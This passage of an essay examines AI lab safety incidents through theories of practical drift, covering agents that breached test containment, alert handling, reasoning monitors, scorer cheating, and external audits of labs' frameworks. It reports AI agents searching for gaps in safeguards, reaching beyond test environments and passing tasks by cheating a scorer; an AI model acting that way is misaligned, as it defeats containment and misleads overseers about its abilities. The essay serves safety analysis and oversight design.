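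AI agents also search for gaps in safeguards, whereas the helicopter crews over Iraq were not trying to get past any. Suppose a single agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a given weakness. If 1,200 agents search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 70%, and if they can communicate, that agent can tell the others. A lab that judges a safeguard by how well it contains a single agent will greatly overestimate its protection against a group.

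### Had practice drifted, or was the set-up wrong from the start?

The open internet connection looks like a mistake in the original set-up. It would be drift only if the two companies once had a procedure for checking connections and gradually stopped following it, and neither has described such a procedure. The overlooked company name is more plausibly drift, because Irregular did normally check for real companies, but one missed check isn't evidence of drift. Irregular's records could help show whether staff had checked the names in, say, 50 earlier tests and slipped once, or had stopped checking months before, which would be drift.

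Leveson's idea of asynchronous evolution explains more, because the models had changed faster than the precautions around them. Anthropic began its cybersecurity tests in February 2025 with 40 capture-the-flag challenges and added harder tests as its models improved. It now writes that a test made up entirely of fictional scenarios may look low-risk, but a capable agent can be a serious threat even in an environment with nothing sensitive in it. The tests could become dangerous without anyone relaxing a rule, because a forgotten internet connection would have mattered much less with a model too weak to break into anything.

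The assumptions behind OpenAI's environment had also become outdated. The company deliberately let the agents install software through a shared internal service, which it considered safer than letting them contact public sites. OpenAI writes that its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. Better models made this design decision obsolete, so the staff who followed the design hadn't drifted.

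The advice on 27 June to let the run continue is harder to classify. A hacking test is expected to set off hacking alerts, so the on-call staff may have thought the test was working as intended. If they had dismissed many similar alerts before, this was a local practice of the kind Snook describes, or a case of Vaughan's normalization if they knew the activity broke a safety standard. If they had no rule for when to stop a test, they had nothing to drift from. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which makes a missing or vague rule the most likely explanation. A log of earlier alerts and how staff handled them could change that judgment.

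The incidents therefore support the last stage of Snook's theory better than the first. People acted on false beliefs about what another group had done, and this harmed outsiders, but there is little sign that anyone had slowly abandoned a written procedure. Missing rules and feedback best explain these cases.

Its success here doesn't carry over directly to public releases, which usually have a date, an owner and several safeguards, while these tests ran with many safeguards deliberately off. But labs use test results to decide on releases. METR's researchers understand that OpenAI's scorer checked only whether an agent had the right answer, so agents could have passed tasks by cheating. An executive relying on those scores might have thought the model better at the intended tasks than it was. That error would tend towards caution, since a higher score calls for stronger safeguards.

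### What changed in who is responsible

OpenAI's most useful change is a set of rules, still being written, that define which teams must respond to a sign of misbehavior, who can halt a run and who can approve restarting it. Under the old arrangement, a worrying test could continue until someone made the case for stopping it. Under the new rules, staff must pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The responders on 27 June had already confirmed that the activity was real, so they would have had to stop the run if somebody had classed the alert as severe.

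OpenAI also now requires the monitors that read models' reasoning to cover all reinforcement learning training and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. This ends the exception for hacking tests, at least for its strongest models. As of August, OpenAI had promised other parts of the plan but not yet put them in place, including a system that would automatically end a test if on-call staff did not answer an alert. OpenAI also said it would review its procedures for tests by outside organizations, according to CyberScoop.

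The company has since shown that it will stop work, with its 11-day halt in September and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. In November it also announced a safety review before each stage of a model's use. The September halt is encouraging, but governments and the press were watching OpenAI closely at the time. It would be more informative to know what the on-call staff do about an ambiguous alert in a quiet month.

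Although responsibility was divided, Anthropic writes that it is making its fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone." It plans to monitor test transcripts continuously and check its contractors' work more rigorously. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a short machine-written summary, adds that the company temporarily halted AI training and made organizational changes.

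Anthropic's principle is a good one if Irregular adopts it too. Suppose that each company, working independently, would check 80% of connections if it thought nobody else would check them. Both would then miss a faulty connection only 4% of the time. But if each skipped half of its checks because it expected the other to do them, both would miss the fault 36% of the time. The companies can avoid most of that danger without new technology if neither treats the other's check as a reason to skip its own.

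Irregular has reportedly cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. That removes doubt about which tests are online, but makes the tests somewhat less realistic. Irregular also plans to document its test set-ups better, improve its monitoring and share information faster. Woodward, a critic, told The Record that Irregular's statement included no dates for these changes and no names of the people responsible. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. Irregular could answer part of that criticism by naming one person at each company who must confirm, before every test, whether the machines can reach the internet.

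## Whether drift can be found before an accident

Woodward complained that no outsider could prove Irregular's statement false, and critics can make a similar complaint about practical drift. If investigators find drift behind every accident but nobody can find it beforehand, the theory explains accidents without helping anyone prevent them.

### The hindsight objection

Researchers mostly learn about drift from organizations that have had a disaster. They seldom examine those that haven't, which may have had the same habits for decades without harming anyone. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, an article on patient safety, calls it "a seemingly universal truth" that people identify early warning signals after a major accident, but acknowledges that the small lapses might not have looked dangerous by themselves.

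Most departures from procedure do no harm, and some help. The F-16 squadron over Iraq went beyond the official arrangements to get the helicopter schedules, and this made its pilots safer.

Someone determined to find drift can also fit the theory to almost any history, so that nothing a lab did would count as evidence against it. If the lab loosens a rule, they can say its standards have drifted. If it tightens the rule, they can cite Snook's cycle, which predicts that staff will drop more of it. If it leaves the rule alone while its models improve, they can say the rule no longer fits the work.

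Engineers found O-ring erosion after nine of the last ten space shuttle flights before the *Challenger* disaster, according to *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023). The review also describes a study by Dillon and colleagues, who found that staff reported fewer and fewer anomalies in the years before both that disaster and the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Dillon and colleagues think staff had probably stopped regarding some problems as anomalies, but reports would also fall if engineers were fixing the problems. NASA had these records before each accident, so someone could have noticed the decline in time, but they would still have had to work out which explanation was right.

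Barkett and colleagues defend their choice of three disasters on the grounds that disasters leave the detailed records this kind of research needs, while intact organizations withhold them. That is a fair defense, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether a particular lab is in danger now.

A better reply is to count what people do on ordinary days. *Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare* proposes that hospitals use long-term trends in electronic medical records to see how common a practice is before they blame it for an accident. Suppose a nurse skipped a check on the day a patient died. If the ward's nurses skip that check on 70% of days, the nurse was following local practice. A rate of 1% would suggest an individual lapse. To learn whether skipping the check is dangerous, the hospital would also have to compare how patients fare with and without it.

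### The review of 33 studies

Barkett and colleagues cite the review of normalization by Sedlar and colleagues, who searched four databases in February 2021 for phrases such as "normalization of deviance" and "risk normalization." The reviewers found 147 papers and kept 33, of which 14 were about healthcare.

Few of the 33 papers contain new observations. By the reviewers' count, 21 relied on secondary data, and seven of the remaining 13 were based on case studies. (21 and 13 add up to 34, so there is a small error somewhere.) One researcher did all the coding. The reviewers describe their model as preliminary and untested, and call for experiments and direct observation.

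In one of the useful exceptions, Naweed and colleagues observed and interviewed train drivers and found that on some journeys drivers routinely ran under caution signals the whole way, so the signals had lost much of their force as warnings. They did not need a collision to discover this. Golinski and Hranchook come closer to Snook's theory with a "silo effect," in which departments work to their own standards and communicate poorly. But they drew on 25 legal claims over cosmetic surgery, so they too started from cases that had gone wrong.

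### Observers in the cockpit

Airlines have a much better method, which is to observe routine flights from the cockpit. In 1994 Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether a three-day course in teamwork had changed how its pilots flew. According to the FAA, analysts realized that the existing data included too little about whether crews followed standard procedures. So Delta and the University of Texas put trained observers in the jump seat, a spare seat in the cockpit, on 480 routine flights.

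This became the line operations safety audit, or LOSA. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports that the LOSA Collaborative had collected observations from more than 20,000 flights at over 70 airlines. Crews can refuse an observer. The data are anonymous and confidential, nobody is punished for what an observer sees, and management and the pilots' association sponsor the audit together.

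Observers record a departure as intentional if the crew openly discusses it or repeats it. For example, if a crew misses the same altitude call four or five times in one phase of flight, observers record one intentional departure. James Klinect, who ran the LOSA Collaborative, admitted that this method is imperfect because observers can't know what a pilot is thinking.

Observers recorded at least one intentional departure from procedure on 49% of flights. Many were small, such as doing a checklist from memory. Crews with no intentional departures made an average of 2.1 unintentional errors per flight, compared with 3.9 for crews with one and 7.5 for crews with two or more. The aircraft also ended up in an undesired state, such as at the wrong speed or height, more often on flights with more intentional departures.

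The US Air Force had similar but less alarming results. *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety* (Cord and Powell, 2024) analyzed 700 Air Mobility Command flights between 2019 and 2023. Crews intentionally departed from procedure on 40% of them. On 10% of flights, the crew failed to catch or correct at least one such departure, but this rarely reduced the margin of safety. The command used the results to simplify checklists and change procedures, much as Leemann recommends.

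These audits show that people can find departures from procedure before an accident. They are weaker evidence that the departures are dangerous, because careless crews might both skip checklists and make more mistakes, without one causing the other. Difficult flights are less likely to explain the link between departures and mistakes, because crews faced about the same number of threats, such as storms, however often they departed from procedure. The counts are probably too low, since the pilots knew someone was watching.

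Departures from procedure are too common to predict a crash. If one flight in a million crashed, and every crash happened on a flight with an intentional departure, only one in 490,000 flights with a departure would crash. This is why Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) put less weight on errors than on how crews manage them. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that observers found errors on 94% of flights in one airline's first audit.

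Lesser mishaps are more useful because there are enough of them to study. About 4% of the flights in the LOSA archive had an unstable approach, such as one flown too fast or too steeply. A tenth of those ended in a landing that was long, short or well off the centerline. That is about 1 flight in 250, so an airline can look for a link between departures from procedure and bad landings without waiting for a crash.

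An observer recorded one case that comes very close to Snook's theory, though nothing went wrong on the flight. Air traffic control told the crew of a Boeing 777 to hold 160 knots on the approach. The captain had the copilot ignore the instruction because he wanted the aircraft to be stable by 1,500 feet, which is a good safety reason. The crew set a speed of 126 knots and never told the controller. Controllers use speed to keep aircraft apart, so this controller was probably relying on a speed that the crew had abandoned.

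Klinect called intentional departures a measure of "procedural drift." But a single audit measures how far crews are from the written procedures at one time, so only repeated audits could show them moving further away. The audits also concentrate on the cockpit, while applying Snook's theory requires knowing what other units believe the crew is doing.

Even good data can go unused. Klinect said that airlines often give the results to staff who are busy with the latest crisis, and that "there's no crisis or urgency associated with predictive data."

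### Checking labs against their own commitments

Nobody has published a count like this for AI labs. Outside researchers have mostly compared public documents with each other.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises from 2023. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on this promise.

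A zero meant only that the researchers had not found enough public evidence. A company that protected its weights well but kept quiet about it, perhaps for good security reasons, would score the same as one that did nothing. The scores therefore measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. They also cover a single period, so they can't show whether any company's conduct had changed.

Some promises are too vague to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies and concluded that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what a company will decide or to determine whether it has kept its commitments. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score only 54%, three times the current median.

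The first systematic measurement of change over time covers the written rules. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of companies' frameworks and compared the changes with each company's own account of them. Eight of the revisions came with an account, and a reader could not fully identify 64% of their material changes from it. The accounts omitted 30% of the material changes entirely. For the rest of the 64%, they at least mentioned the type of commitment affected.

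Google DeepMind, for example, used to define one danger threshold partly by a doubling of the rate of AI progress from 2020–2024 levels. It replaced the doubling with "substantially accelerating from historical rates," while its announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Zhu also found that 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. Counting those as strengthening lowers the share to about 48%, although a new commitment to publish a summary hardly makes up for dropping a safeguard. Companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings but only 52% of strengthenings. This suggests concern for appearances more than innocent drift, but Zhu doesn't infer intent, and people who write accounts of changes may be keener to describe what they added.

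The exact percentages are uncertain. AI models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. The models often disagreed about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. But two other models produced similar overall rates on a sample of 50 commitments.

Barkett and colleagues proposed a test of whether labs are normalizing deviance or learning. If labs are normalizing deviance, their policies should become more permissive over time and include more firmly established provisions for matching competitors. If labs are learning, the policies should gain better-defined or stricter thresholds. Zhu completed half of this test by measuring the direction of the changes. Someone would still have to compare the timing of the changes with safety findings and competitors' releases.

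Changing a rule can also hide drift. Suppose a framework requires tests every three months, staff let the interval slip to five, and the company then changes the rule to six. An auditor who reads only the new text will find full compliance. Anthropic avoided this in 2024 by disclosing a late test when it lengthened its testing interval.

### What an outside review would have to examine

An outside compliance review could look at what staff actually do. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out options from minimal to comprehensive. In the minimal version, a large accounting firm reads public documents and organization charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the comprehensive version, held every 12 months, accountants and technical experts also examine internal reports, interview staff,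 and inspect monitoring systems and code. The company publishes a summary and delays some work until it complies in key areas.

The minimal version would almost certainly miss drift, since the operation over Iraq also looked well coordinated on an organization chart. To find drift, a reviewer at a lab would need the records of ordinary updates. If staff had skipped the required safety review for one in ten small updates, a reviewer who checked 30 of them at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one skipped review.

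Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees perform better when they expect an audit. This helps safety, but a reviewer who arrives in March may not see how people work in other months. Records from earlier months would help fill that gap. Some staff may tell an outsider about problems they have kept from senior management, while others may say less for fear of the consequences.

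Auditors can also miss unwritten practices. *Compliance and initiative* describes a unit that makes radioactive drugs, where workers coped with leaks by tying knots and cutting grooves in vials. Audits were good at finding deviations, but they could miss things because they did not compare the work as written with the work as done.

Reviews can also create security risks. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who discovered a security weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. Internal auditors would avoid some of this risk, but outsiders might not trust their findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices.

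A lab can also pass a review because its rules are easy to follow. Just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, to satisfy the law. Gallagher criticizes the framework for defining levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards, and says an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance. Checking whether the rules are good enough would take what Homewood and colleagues call an *adequacy review*, which their proposal leaves out.

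### Departures that labs have reported themselves

For now, much of what outsiders know comes from the labs' own admissions. Anthropic's policy was about 13 months old when the company admitted its late test and other small lapses in October 2024, so the public learned of them at most about 13 months after they happened, though staff could have known much sooner.

Three of the security failures of 2026, at Anthropic and OpenAI, each took more than six weeks to discover, and one took at least 12 weeks. They probably weren't drift, but they give a rough idea of how long drift could go undiscovered, since it doesn't usually set off an alarm or leave an outside victim who might complain.

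A lab that reports three departures from its policy may be safer than one that reports none, because the second may not have looked for them. Delta's pilots were surely making intentional departures before the airline put observers in its cockpits, but it had no comparable count of them. Outsiders depend most on a lab's own reports for departures during training, because customers see only the finished model and can't tell whether staff followed the stated policy.

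### Laws and pledges that could produce the data

Several legal duties and voluntary pledges could make labs' conduct easier to check, but most of them produce documents about the rules.

| Law or pledge | When | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | A published framework that the company must follow, and a justification for each material change within 30 days |
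| EU Code of Practice | Already applies to companies that have signed it | A yearly assessment of the framework, and a changelog with each update |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Since November 2026 | Assessments of safeguards by outsiders working inside the company |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Outside auditors |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | A published framework that the company must follow |
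| Illinois's SB 315 | From 2028 | Audits |

SB 53 requires a large developer to "comply with" its own framework, in the wording METR quotes, so the state has a reason to ask for records when it suspects a violation. But under the law, nobody is assigned to look for violations that the state doesn't already suspect. Gallagher calls the lack of independent verification one of the main gaps in the current rules. The RAISE Act will similarly require companies to publish a framework and follow it. It takes effect on 1 January, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

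The duty to explain revisions has not yet made them much clearer. Zhu found that companies failed to fully identify 60% of material changes in revisions before 2026 and 67% in later ones, though this compares only three earlier revisions with five later ones. Anthropic's compliance framework lists the changes across four versions, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the list. Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the text, like those Anthropic publishes, would meet that requirement.

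Companies that have signed the Code must send the EU's AI Office each update within five business days. The Office could therefore repeat Zhu's measurement for every signatory without a new law, but it could not tell from those texts whether a research team still sends small updates for review.

Embedded evaluators are the closest equivalent to the observer in the jump seat, if they can watch ordinary work as well as major launches. But SB 53 makes it harder for a lab to promise that nobody will be punished, because a recorded departure from the lab's framework could be evidence that the lab broke the law. A lab could let evaluators publish the total number of departures without naming teams, but it would still need to act on any departure that endangered people.

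### Observations that would count for and against drift

An evaluator with access to a lab's records could test Snook's theory before anything went wrong. Small updates are the best place to look, because there are many of them and executives rarely watch them. Suppose staff reviewed 95 of 100 small updates in the first half of a year and 80 of 100 in the second. A fall that large would very rarely happen by chance, but with only 20 updates in each half, a fall from 19 reviews to 16 easily could.

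The evaluator should write down in advance which results would count against drift, so that nobody can fit the story to the data afterwards.

| What to check | Would count for practical drift | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| How often staff carried out a required review | Nearly always at first, then less and less during quiet months | Equally often throughout, or never |
| Who knew about the skipped reviews | Mostly the team that skipped them | Executives who had agreed to them |
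| What the written rule required | A review that staff had once carried out | Nothing, or something that teams had always read differently |
| What happened after an incident | Staff followed the rule again, then gradually stopped | Staff followed the rule again and kept doing so |
| When mistakes caused harm | Mostly when teams suddenly had to rely on each other | Equally often when teams worked separately |

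No single row would be enough to show drift. Reviews might become rarer because the safety team had found a better test, for instance, in which case the other teams should know about it. The evaluator would also need to examine teams that had caused no trouble. If their reviews had declined just as much, the decline might be real drift but would be a poor warning of danger.

The most informative check would be to ask each team how often it thinks the others follow the rules, and compare the answers with the records. Suppose the research team submits 60% of its small updates for review. If the product team guesses 95%, it is relying on checks that often don't happen, as the F-15 pilots did. If it guesses about 60%, Snook's explanation fails for those two teams, even though the research team skips review for 40% of its small updates.
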